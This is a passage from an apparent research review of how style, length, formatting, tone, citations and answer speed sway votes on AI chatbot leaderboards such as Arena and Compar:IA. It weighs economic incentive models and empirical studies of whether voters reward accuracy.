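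The first few fixes are usually the easiest, so assuming that every week of work brings the same improvement exaggerates the result. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) allow for diminishing returns in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. In their model, developers divide investment among several capabilities to maximise their win rate minus their costs, and they may still invest nothing in some capabilities. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive in one capability as in the other, and each invests only in its strength, although the leaderboard weights both capabilities equally. A capability gets no investment if even the first unit costs more than it gains in votes. But if some errors take very little effort to fix, a developer will fix those even when few voters check, so developers seem more likely to neglect accuracy than to abandon it completely.

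The result also depends on how far the two goals compete for the same staff and computing time. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI benchmarks and shows that a lab's best choice of effort follows the weight the score puts on each item, adjusted for what each kind of improvement costs. A benchmark's designer chooses those weights, whereas voters on a preference leaderboard set them unintentionally, at roughly 1 for polish and $r$ for accuracy.

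With effort $p$ on polish and $q$ on accuracy, let the total cost be $\tfrac{1}{2}(p^2 + q^2 + 2\kappa p q)$. The number $\kappa$ says how much work on one goal raises the cost of work on the other. Applying the formula of Haupt and colleagues to this case gives

$$q = \frac{r - \kappa}{1 - \kappa^2}$$

and zero if $r$ is below $\kappa$. At a checking rate of 0.1, the developer puts no effort into accuracy if $\kappa$ is 0.5, and a tenth as much as into polish if $\kappa$ is 0. If $\kappa$ is −0.5, so that work on each goal makes the other cheaper, accuracy gets 0.8 units of effort and polish 1.4, even though hardly anyone checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about teaching. Paying for test scores is more attractive if teaching the basics makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking.

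The effort model describes only the incentive that comes from votes. Developers have other reasons to care about accuracy, since paying customers may complain about mistakes and buyers may consult factuality benchmarks.

### Who gains from easier checking

Developers can also influence the checking rate. They can make checking easier by attaching a source to each claim or including a test that the user can run, or harder by burying a doubtful claim in the middle of a long paragraph. In the voting example, A loses about 30 points for every 0.1 rise in the checking rate, so its developer would want checking to be difficult and B's developer would want it to be easy.

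Rehsmann and colleagues modelled a contest of this kind between two sellers. The better firm always works to make the ranking more precise. The worse firm sometimes tries to make it less precise, but never fully cancels out the better firm's efforts. In one example, where one product has three times the quality of the other, the better firm adds 1.083 units of information and the worse firm removes 0.042. Under the example's ranking formula, the better product then comes first about 76% of the time. Competition also makes the ranking more precise than the two firms would choose as a cartel.

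This is more encouraging than the effort model because it gives the developer of the more accurate model a reason to help voters check. But it assumes that the contest is a coin toss when voters have no information, and that any information favours the better product. A preference leaderboard does not satisfy this assumption. In the voting example, the less accurate model gets 60% of the votes when nobody checks, so the developer of the more accurate model has to raise the checking rate to 0.23 just to get half the votes.

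Consumers in the contest model lose from a more precise ranking because both firms raise their prices, which cannot happen to voters.

### When style is an honest signal

Much of this worry disappears if $\kappa$ is negative, and it might be. A model that can apply a tax rule correctly can also set out the different cases in a neat table, while one that can't will have trouble filling in the columns. A voter who knows nothing about tax could then treat the table as evidence of accuracy, and votes based on style could favor the more accurate model even if nobody checked the facts.

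The theory behind this argument comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). An employer can observe applicants' education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. A level of education $y$ costs the less productive group $y$ and the more productive group $y/2$, and it doesn't make either group more productive.

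Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. Reaching $y^*$ costs the less productive workers $y^*$ and the more productive ones $y^*/2$. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers qualify, and the employer's belief that educated workers are better is correct. This works only because education costs the more productive workers less. If it cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

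It is easy to add this idea to the voting model. Let the style gap be

$$s = b a + e$$

where $b$ measures how strongly good presentation goes with accuracy, and $e$ is the part of style that has nothing to do with accuracy. If $b$ is 0.3, a model two units less accurate than its rival will typically be 0.6 units behind in style as well. It then wins only 35% of the votes even if nobody checks. The polished but inaccurate model in the first example would have to be an exception, with an $e$ of 1.0, and the ranking as a whole could still be roughly right.

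*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) finds a comparable pattern in a model of online platforms that promote whatever attracts engagement. In equilibrium, creators who use more tricks such as clickbait headlines invest at least as much in quality as those who use fewer. *Signaling to Experts* extends Spence's job-market model to employers who differ in how well they can judge workers directly. This is closer to a leaderboard, where some voters check the facts and the rest rely on appearances.

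The signalling argument is plausible for some traits and weak for others. Headings and bold type take almost no effort to produce, since a developer can instruct a model to use them. Under Spence's condition, they should be very weak evidence of quality once everyone knows that voters like them. A long derivation in which every step follows from the one before is much harder for a weak model to produce, so it is probably a better sign of quality.

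A more serious problem is the lack of feedback. In Spence's model, employers learn how productive workers are after hiring them, so they would stop paying more for education if it stopped predicting productivity. Voters who never learn which answer was correct cannot adjust in this way. They may have learned to trust well-organised writing by reading books and reports, which took effort to organise well, and they may keep trusting it after every model can produce it on demand.

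An honest signal can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, the employer learns no more from an education threshold of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, but productive workers need almost twice as much education to meet it. Likewise, if voters treat length as a sign of knowledge, accurate models may have to write ever longer answers to stand out, even if longer answers tend to come from better models.

A preference for a visible trait therefore does not prove that votes are distorted. *What Wins a Vote?*, for example, finds that models that use more formatting have higher ratings on Compar:IA, but formatting could be either a distraction or an honest signal of accuracy. A better test is to remove the effect of style from the ranking and compare the result with an independent measure of accuracy. Agreement with that measure should improve if style is mostly a distraction and get worse if it is mostly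 an honest signal.

### Seven predictions

The voting model implies only that votes reward whatever traits people notice and like. The second, third and fourth predictions below therefore also assume that citations, confidence and length impress voters who do not check the facts.

1. Style counts for more, relative to accuracy, where checking is harder. One unit of accuracy is worth about $r$ units of style, so accuracy should have less influence on votes about drug interactions than on votes about simple arithmetic. The effect of style on its own may hardly change, because people who check also like a clear layout. The prediction fails if accuracy differences of the same size sway votes equally on both kinds of question.

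2. Signs of verification win votes whether or not they are sound. Someone who doesn't open the links in an answer sees only that there are six of them. An experiment in which voters rewarded relevant citations but gave no credit for irrelevant ones would count against this.

3. Confident answers beat hedged answers that are equally accurate. Confidence is visible at once, but a voter has to check the facts to find out whether the doubt was justified. If people who cannot check are indifferent, or prefer the answer that admits uncertainty, the prediction is wrong.

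4. Answers grow longer than the question requires. This is a form of overtreatment, and it costs the voter nothing but reading time. Evidence against it would be that voters like a trimmed answer just as much as the full version, or that developers climb the ranking without making their models' answers longer.

5. Experts give more weight to accuracy than lay voters do. In the model, experts simply have a higher checking rate. Suppose both groups see the same pairs of answers and choose the same winners, even when one answer contains a serious error. Then either the lay voters are checking well or the experts are not checking much.

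6. Developers who compete for votes shift effort towards visible traits. More attractive answers are not sufficient evidence of this, since style and accuracy may improve together. The question is whether accuracy suffers. The prediction fails if models that developers have tuned to win votes improve on factuality benchmarks as fast as similar models that they have tuned for other purposes.

7. The distortion shrinks where errors show themselves. Voters who run a program will notice if it crashes. Rankings by votes should therefore agree more closely with tests of correctness for runnable code than for medical advice. If they do not, voters are probably not running the code, or undetected errors were not the main source of the distortion in the first place.

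## How length, formatting and tone affect votes

Several of these predictions concern traits that a program can count. Arena has counted some of them since August 2024, when Li and colleagues introduced style control. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models from its own votes using the same method, style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

The idea of correcting for length came from tests in which a language model, rather than a person, picks the better of two answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could sway such a judge. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The researchers then fitted a regression that included the difference in length, and set that difference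 to zero to estimate the win rates for answers of equal length. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

### The regression behind style control

Arena's version counts four things in each answer: tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature it computes a relative difference between the two answers,

$$d = \frac{x_A - x_B}{x_A + x_B}$$

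where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the counts. Dividing by the sum makes a gap of 20 tokens matter more between short answers. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, $d$ is 0.33, while for answers of 520 and 500 tokens it is only 0.02. Arena then rescales each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles. With $z_k$ for the rescaled difference in feature $k$, the regression becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = S\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

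where $S$ is the logistic function, as before.

The style coefficient $\gamma_k$ gives the change in the log odds that A wins when A's answer has one standard deviation more of feature $k$ and all else in the regression stays the same. The model coefficient $\beta$ now measures strength in battles where the two answers match on all four features.

Since every model has its own $\beta$, Arena estimates $\gamma$ mainly by comparing battles between the same models. If models win more often when they write more than usual, the length coefficient is positive. Arena also applies that coefficient to lasting differences in length between models. Suppose one model beats another 55% of the time, a lead of about 35 points, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. With a length coefficient of 0.249, Arena's estimate in 2024, style control turns the lead into a deficit of about 8 points.

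This kind of adjustment can create a loophole. Dubois and colleagues fitted a separate length coefficient for each model, so a developer could have shortened its model's weak answers, and the regression would have attributed the losses to length. They penalized large length coefficients to prevent this. Arena uses one coefficient per feature for all models, which should make the loophole much harder to exploit.

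### Arena's estimates in 2024 and 2025

The original version of Li and colleagues' post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), gives the coefficients for three versions of the regression.

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length had the largest effect on votes. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 28%, enough to turn an even contest into a 56% chance, while one standard deviation of extra bold text raised the odds by 2%. Leaving length out of the regression tripled the coefficient for bold text, because longer answers also tend to contain more formatting.

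When Arena controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose high rank had puzzled many users, fell from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th overall, and to a tie for first on a subset of hard prompts. The post also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts.

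The leading scores were so close that even the small formatting coefficients moved models several places. Controlling for length alone put GPT-4o-mini 8th, and adding the three formatting features put it 11th.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers to the analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash, another language model, labelled each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative (angry or sarcastic, for example) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic or cheerful). The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral, −0.043 for negative and −0.003 for very negative. All were much smaller than the length coefficient of 0.238. Emojis made almost no difference, with a coefficient of −0.004.

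Differences in win rate look larger for tone. Each figure below is the percentage of votes that answers in the row's tone won against answers in the column's tone.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
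| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |

Answers in a calm, factual tone lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative ones. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and prefer the one that does it properly.

This table probably exaggerates the effect of tone, since it doesn't control for which model wrote the answer or how long it was. When the team left length and formatting out of the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, which suggests that cheerful answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted. With all the controls included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

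### 137,293 votes in French

*What Wins a Vote?*, from September 2026, is the most detailed analysis so far. It covers 116 models and 137,293 votes on Compar:IA that had a clear winner. Its measurements include only the text that was on the screen when the person voted, which matters because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

In the regression with five formatting features, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning. The same increase was associated with 9.1% higher odds for headers, 6.6% for lists and 3.5% for emojis, while code blocks had no detectable association with winning. Each feature had a stronger association when it was alone in the regression (22.3% for headers, for example), because formatting features tend to appear together.

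The paper then added length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety to the analysis. It measured variety mainly as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on the answer's total length. The figure for bold text fell to 11.0%, and the figure for length was 8.3%. Vocabulary variety had a stronger association than either, at 16.8%. An answer full of specific technical terms also repeats itself less, so this association may not reflect elegant writing.

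An 11.0% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%, which is worth about 18 points on Arena's scale. The effect on one vote is modest, but a developer can add bold text to every answer. Controlling for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard uses a simpler control for length and formatting. In late July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th there without the control and first with it.

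Length mattered less in the French study than on Arena, and bold text mattered more, but the effect sizes are not directly comparable because Arena standardises the relative difference between answers and the French study standardises the raw difference. Length also had the largest coefficient in the French data before the vocabulary measures, which overlap with it, were added. The effect of length seems to level off. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among longer ones.

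These features leave out most of what decides a vote. Even with all of them included, the regression correctly predicted the winner in only 64% of the battles used to fit it.

Bold text had a much weaker association with winning in longer conversations. When people voted after a single exchange, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% when they voted after two or more. With length and language included in the analysis, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The association with vocabulary variety hardly changed. The weaker association for bold text would fit with voters relying on layout when they know little else about a model, and less once they have seen how it handles a correction. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may read more carefully or have different questions.

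### Do hard-to-check topics show a stronger effect?

The first prediction was that style matters more relative to accuracy where answers are harder to check. *What Wins a Vote?* allows a rough test because it also estimates the association between bold text and votes separately for 14 subjects.

| Subject | Higher odds with bold | Subject | Higher odds with bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and government | 63.7% | Environment | 22.3% |
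| Law and justice | 43.9% | Society and social issues | 21.6% |
| Health and medicine | 36.0% | Natural science and technology | 20.9% |
| Personal development and career | 35.3% | Entertainment, travel and hobbies | 19.1% |
| Arts | 34.8% | Culture and cultural geography | 18.0% |
| Food and cooking | 24.1% | Business, economics and finance | 16.9% |
| Daily life and home | 22.7% | Education | 15.0% |

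The order of subjects only partly fits the theory. Politics, law and health are at the top, which seems to support it, because law and medicine are textbook credence goods and few voters can check a claim about either. But financial advice is also a textbook credence good, and business, economics and finance are second from the bottom. Arts are near the top, although many questions about art are matters of taste. The authors warn against reading much into the order, because the smaller subjects have wide margins of error. For three of them, the margin includes an effect of zero.

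Roughly sorting the prompts by task also gives mixed results. Bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning a vote for advice, which is hard to check, but also with 28.1% higher odds for code, which a voter could run. The sorting relied on unvalidated keywords, and a third of the prompts fitted no category.

The test would be weak even with precise estimates, because it measures how much style affects votes but not how much accuracy does. In the voting model, people who check the facts respond less to layout only when one answer is so much more accurate that accuracy decides their vote. If the accuracy gap is 2, the effect of a small improvement in style on voters who check is about 40% of its effect on those who do not. So a stronger effect of bold text in law fits the theory, but an equal effect would not have refuted it.

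### Scale's Showdown

Arena and Compar:IA mostly attract people who come to compare models. Showdown, a leaderboard from the data company Scale AI, interrupts people who are already using the company's chat application. It occasionally shows them a second, anonymous answer from another model beside the one from the model they were using. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) controls for differences in length, formatting and loading time.

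Showdown's users also preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (The figures don't add up to 100% because of ties.) These are raw win rates, and Scale AI published no style coefficients to compare with those of Arena or Compar:IA, so only the direction of the preference can be compared. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers were among the longest, from first to fourth. Scale AI reports that 89% of these users held a degree, so the preference for long answers does not seem to be limited to people with little education.

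OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text when Scale AI requested answers through the developer interface, and Scale AI showed users that text without adding formatting. When Scale AI controlled for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth to fifth. Part of o3's low rank was therefore probably due to a technical default that a developer could change with one line of instructions.

Slower answers also did better. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Slow models often reason at length before they answer, so their answers may be better.

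### What happens when style is removed from the ranking

*What Wins a Vote?* tested whether style mainly distracts voters by comparing the raw and controlled rankings with capability benchmarks, which score models using tasks with known solutions, not votes. The main benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many such tests and covers 38 of the Compar:IA models.

The raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.717. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and also controlling for length and language lowered it to 0.635. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlations were 0.753, 0.741 and 0.664. The formatting-controlled ranking agreed less well than the raw one with all seven benchmarks that the authors could use.

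The seven differences between the raw and formatting-controlled rankings all pointed in the same direction, but none was statistically clear. Their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the benchmarks cover many of the same models. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that the control moved furthest on the public leaderboard, had no score on the Epoch index. The benchmarks also test skill in mathematics, science and programming, which is different from getting the facts right about a rental contract.

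Even so, this is a problem for the view that style control recovers the true ranking. The larger drop after controlling for length and vocabulary suggests that these traits carry some information about quality, which is consistent with the signalling argument. The evidence on formatting alone is too weak to show whether controlling for it helps or harms.

### Why the regressions cannot separate bias from quality

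The benchmark result leaves open whether bold text itself wins votes. Suppose the log odds of a vote are really

$$\beta_A - \beta_B + \delta z + \theta q$$

where $z$ is the difference in bold text and $q$ is a difference in quality that voters respond to but nobody has measured. The number $\delta$ is the effect of the bold text itself, and $\theta$ is the effect of quality. If answers with more bold also tend to be better, so that $q$ is on average $\lambda z$, a regression without $q$ will give a style coefficient of roughly

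$$\gamma \approx \delta + \theta\lambda$$

The French estimate of 19.0% higher odds corresponds to $\gamma = 0.174$. Bold text might sway voters and be unrelated to quality, with $\delta = 0.174$ and $\lambda = 0$. Or voters might not care about bold text but reward the quality that accompanies it, with $\delta = 0$ and $\theta\lambda = 0.174$. A model might, for instance, put key terms in bold mostly when it has several distinct points to make. The votes would look the same in both cases, and style control would make the same subtraction, which would remove a bias in the first case but penalise a model for giving good answers in the second.

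Giving every model its own coefficient does not solve this, because quality varies between answers from the same model. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the problem step by step is longer and also more likely to be right.

Because hardly any voters check accuracy, it has little effect on votes and can explain little of the coefficient on bold text, even if answers with bold text tend to be more accurate. But $q$ also includes qualities that voters can see, such as whether an answer covers the whole question, and these could explain more of the coefficient.

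Knowing $\delta$ would also not settle what to do about the ranking. Bold text might sway voters directly and also be more common in the answers of better models, in which case removing its effect would make the ranking less accurate. An experiment can show whether a trait changes votes, but the benchmark comparison is a better guide to whether the trait also predicts quality.

### Experiments that vary the presentation

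In an early experiment, *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers. They took 40 questions that needed no special expertise and had GPT-4 write twelve versions of each answer, which they checked and edited by hand. Some versions were correct, and others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. In one answer with major errors, the advice for dealing with stress included drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

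Among 377 online crowd workers, long answers with about three major factual errors earned a rating of 1,025, against 970 for short answers with no errors. That gap implies that the wrong answer would win about 58% of the time. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while three major errors lowered a long answer's rating by only 66. A smaller group of judges with master's degrees rated the short correct answers well above the long wrong ones, at 1,029 against 892.

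This is consistent with workers rarely checking the answers, since the errors were often absurd and the questions were easy. But a 100-word answer also says more than a 50-word one, and the workers may reasonably have wanted the extra detail. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that crowd workers gave little weight to errors than that they were biased towards length.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues came closer to changing only the wording in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In their second experiment, 179 people saw a question with a language model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answer to each question stayed the same, but the explanation was long, short or missing, and the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

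People trusted longer explanations more, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident wording also had a strong effect. Participants trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least.

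These results support the predictions about length and confidence only indirectly, because participants estimated how likely an answer was to be correct rather than choosing between two answers. Someone could believe a long explanation and still prefer a short one. The experimenters also told participants who saw trivia questions not to look anything up, which ruled out the most obvious way of checking the answers. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the result depends more on the readers than on the models.

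*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that assertive writing had a similar effect. The researchers instructed models to write more or less assertively, then asked people to mark factual errors. Crowd workers reported more errors than usual in the unassertive answers, whereas expert annotators found fewer. The unassertive answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, so the instructions changed the content as well as the tone.

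Only one of these experiments used live votes on a leaderboard with the wording held fixed, and it resulted from an attempt to save money. In March 2026 Compar:IA began storing models' first answers. When a visitor typed a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to have the model write a new answer or reuse a stored one. A new answer appeared bit by bit as the model wrote it, over a median of 4.3 seconds, while a stored answer filled its side of the screen in about 0.3 seconds.

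Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Worth the Wait?* that, among answers to the same prompt, showing a stored answer all at once instead of gradually lowered its chance of winning a vote by 25.8 percentage points. The 265 texts that received votes in both forms won 57% of them when the text appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. That difference is about 200 points on Arena's scale, several times the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text.

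Voters could also explain their choice with a label. When the same text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Voters may therefore mark an answer as incorrect without having found a mistake in it.

Many of the repeated prompts were short and simple, such as a request for the capital of France, and the ten most common made up 62% of the answers in the draw. Most voters could judge such answers without help, so the effect is not limited to credence goods. If both answers name Paris, voters have to choose between them on something other than accuracy. But the penalty was no smaller for long answers. The estimates rose from 19 points for the shortest to 48 for the longest, though a direct test for a trend with length was inconclusive. Part of the penalty came from the contrast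 with a rival answer that was still being written.

The same paper casts doubt on Scale AI's idea that users reward a long wait. Heavy traffic sometimes slowed a model's answers regardless of what the visitor had asked. Answers that appeared gradually won no more votes than usual when traffic delayed them. Showdown has different users and a different interface, so its users may still have rewarded the delay. A simpler explanation is that slower models wrote answers that people liked better.

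Developers only partly control how fast text appears, though, because it also depends on the website. Nobody in these studies changed the bold text or headings in otherwise identical answers and then counted votes. LMSYS said in August 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting, and two years later *What Wins a Vote?* was still calling for one. A site could remove the bold text from a random half of its answers before showing them. If layout helps people judge a model mainly when they know little else about it, removing the bold text should change more votes after a single exchange than after several.

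## Whether voters reward accurate answers

Voters can see at a glance that an answer is long or uses bold text, but finding out whether it is true takes work. Search Arena, a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web and cite their sources, is one place to test whether voters do that work. It opened on 18 March 2025, and Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes there over about seven weeks.

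### Citations that do not support the claim

To test whether voters cared what the cited pages contained, the researchers took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and collected more than 20,000 web pages cited in the answers. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims, paired each claim with the page cited for it, and compared the two.

Each pair of a claim and its cited source got one of three labels. Suppose an answer says that a phone's battery lasts 20 hours and links to a review. The label is "support" if the review also gives 20 hours, "contradict" if it gives 14 hours, and "irrelevant" if it discusses only the camera. Human experts checked a subset of the labels.

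The researchers added counts of each type of citation to the Bradley-Terry regression, much as Arena adds length and formatting. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so an increase of one standard deviation in either was associated with roughly a third higher odds of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

This fits the prediction that signs of verification win votes whether or not they are sound. Some of the irrelevant citations were to loosely related sources, and others were attached to inferences that went slightly beyond what the page said. A voter would usually have had to open the page to see the problem.

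The data can't establish that the two coefficients are as similar as they look. With about 800 conversations, the margin of error on each is at least 0.14 in either direction, so supporting citations could have a noticeably larger effect than irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations may have shown no effect because models seldom cite pages that contradict their answers.

Miroyan and colleagues also stress that their results are correlational. A model that cites many pages may have done more research, and voters may have liked the results rather than the links. The labels also don't measure truth, because a correct claim can come with a useless link and a cited page can contain the same mistake as the answer.

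The effect of the number of citations also varied with the type of request. It was largest for requests for analysis, such as the pros and cons of nuclear energy, and not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with installing software. Credence-goods theory would predict this difference, because people can test an installation guide by trying it but can't easily check an analysis. But people may also just want fewer references when installing software.

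Length mattered less when people wanted a single fact, such as who invented the lambda calculus. The length coefficient was 0.156 for these factual lookups and 0.334 for all requests together, which correspond to 17% and 40% higher odds of winning. Voters still tended to prefer the longer answer to a factual lookup, even though those answers already averaged 168 words, far more than a name or a date needs.

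### Answers without visible citations

The same team also matched Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search against the same model without it on the ordinary text leaderboard, with links turned off so that voters could not see any citations. Voters were about evenly split. The version with search won 143 battles, lost 156 and tied 245.

On factual lookups, however, voters preferred the version with search. If they had no preference, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 80 tries. The researchers looked at eight kinds of request, so the chance of at least one such result is closer to one in eleven. But web search should help with factual lookups, so a fluke is less likely than that figure suggests.

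Voters' preference for the version of Gemini with web search is some of the best evidence that they reward accuracy. Search greatly improved Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA, a factuality benchmark of short questions with known answers, so the version with search probably made fewer mistakes. But voters may instead have liked answers that looked more precise, since they can notice an exact date without knowing whether it is right. In a sample of answers to factual lookups, 54% of those written with search contained exact dates, figures or other technical details, compared with 41% of those written without it, though the difference was not statistically significant.

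### Accurate models and popular models

Comparing whole models is another way to look for an effect of accuracy. The table shows the share of Search Arena battles that each of ten models won and its accuracy on a sample of 500 SimpleQA questions. All ten could search the web. The Sonar models come from the search company Perplexity, and "high" marks versions that retrieve more web material. Factual requests here include both lookups and summaries of facts from several sources.

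| Model | Win rate, all requests | Win rate, factual requests | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 68.3% | 90.6% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (high) | 66.6% | 68.8% | 91.8% |
| Sonar Pro (high) | 63.7% | 59.9% | 93.2% |
| Sonar Reasoning | 60.1% | 58.8% | 92.6% |
| Sonar Pro | 57.5% | 56.8% | 92.6% |
| Sonar | 55.8% | 54.8% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8% | 54.5% | 89.8% |
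| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7% | 42.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o (high) | 34.8% | 36.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.3% | 30.3% | 91.2% |

More accurate models tended to win more often, with a correlation of 0.58. Based on the figures in the table, the correlation was weaker on factual requests (0.47) than on all other requests (0.66), whereas it should be stronger on factual requests if voters rewarded accuracy.

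Ten models are far too few to support either conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation runs from about −0.08 to 0.89, and dropping GPT-4o mini alone would raise the correlation from 0.58 to 0.73. All ten models also scored between 89% and 93% on accuracy, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points each, so much of the difference between them could be luck.

GPT-4o mini was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro on these short questions, but its win rate was less than half as high. Accuracy on short facts therefore did not set the popular models apart. Voters may still have rewarded accuracy, since the models may have differed more in how well they handled longer questions, where there are more ways to be wrong.

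### How often people notice errors

Planting errors in answers is the most direct way to find out whether people notice them. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the researchers changed one to three details, such as a name, number or date, in one of each pair of long factual answers. They tried not to alter the style. Three people then judged every pair.

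On average, raters called 18% of the pairs a tie. When they chose an answer, they picked the more accurate one 77% of the time. So about 63% of all judgments favoured the more accurate answer, and 19% favoured the one with planted errors. If people who missed the errors were equally likely to pick either answer, raters noticed the errors in about 44% of cases.

That figure is a rough estimate of the checking rate, and it is encouraging because the more accurate model in the invented example with two kinds of voter needed a rate of only about 23% to overcome its rival's better style. But participants in a study of answer quality probably read more carefully than visitors to a free website. The errors were also easy to look up, unlike a flawed argument or a missing exception to a tax rule.

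Steyvers and colleagues found that people who saw one answer at a time were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In their first experiment, which used the models' normal explanations, 122 participants rated a right answer above a wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time. Someone who recognised the right answer in a fifth of cases and guessed in the rest would do about as well.

The models' internal confidence, meaning the probability that a model assigned to its answer, separated right from wrong answers 75% to 78% of the time, but this useful information about reliability did not reach the reader. Participants also had little knowledge of their own to add. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer had been right 39% of the time.

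These questions were hard for laypeople, and participants had no second answer to compare with the first. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also found that people have some ability to tell good answers from bad, as participants were significantly more confident in a language model's correct responses than in its incorrect ones.

Confident wording seems to make errors harder to notice, though the evidence dates from 2023. The table shows error rates from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, an experiment on assertive writing in which the researchers themselves were the expert annotators.

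| Requested style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowd workers found the fewest there. The crowd workers were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google and were paid twice as much as for rating the answers, so they had more reason to look things up than a visitor to Arena does.

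The researchers marked only about 300 answers themselves, across five styles, so each percentage is based on about 60 answers. They also say their marks are not strictly unbiased. The gap for assertive answers is so large that neither problem is likely to explain all of it, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

The same study shows that people may report errors in an answer simply because they dislike it. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes swapped in an answer the same model had written for a different question. Crowd workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Voters on Compar:IA similarly marked answers as incorrect more often just because the text had appeared all at once.

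### What checking costs

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied what people say they want from AI systems and what they choose, using PRISM, a collection of survey answers and chatbot conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When asked to describe how an AI model should behave, 49% of participants mentioned truthfulness, more than twice as many as mentioned any other quality.

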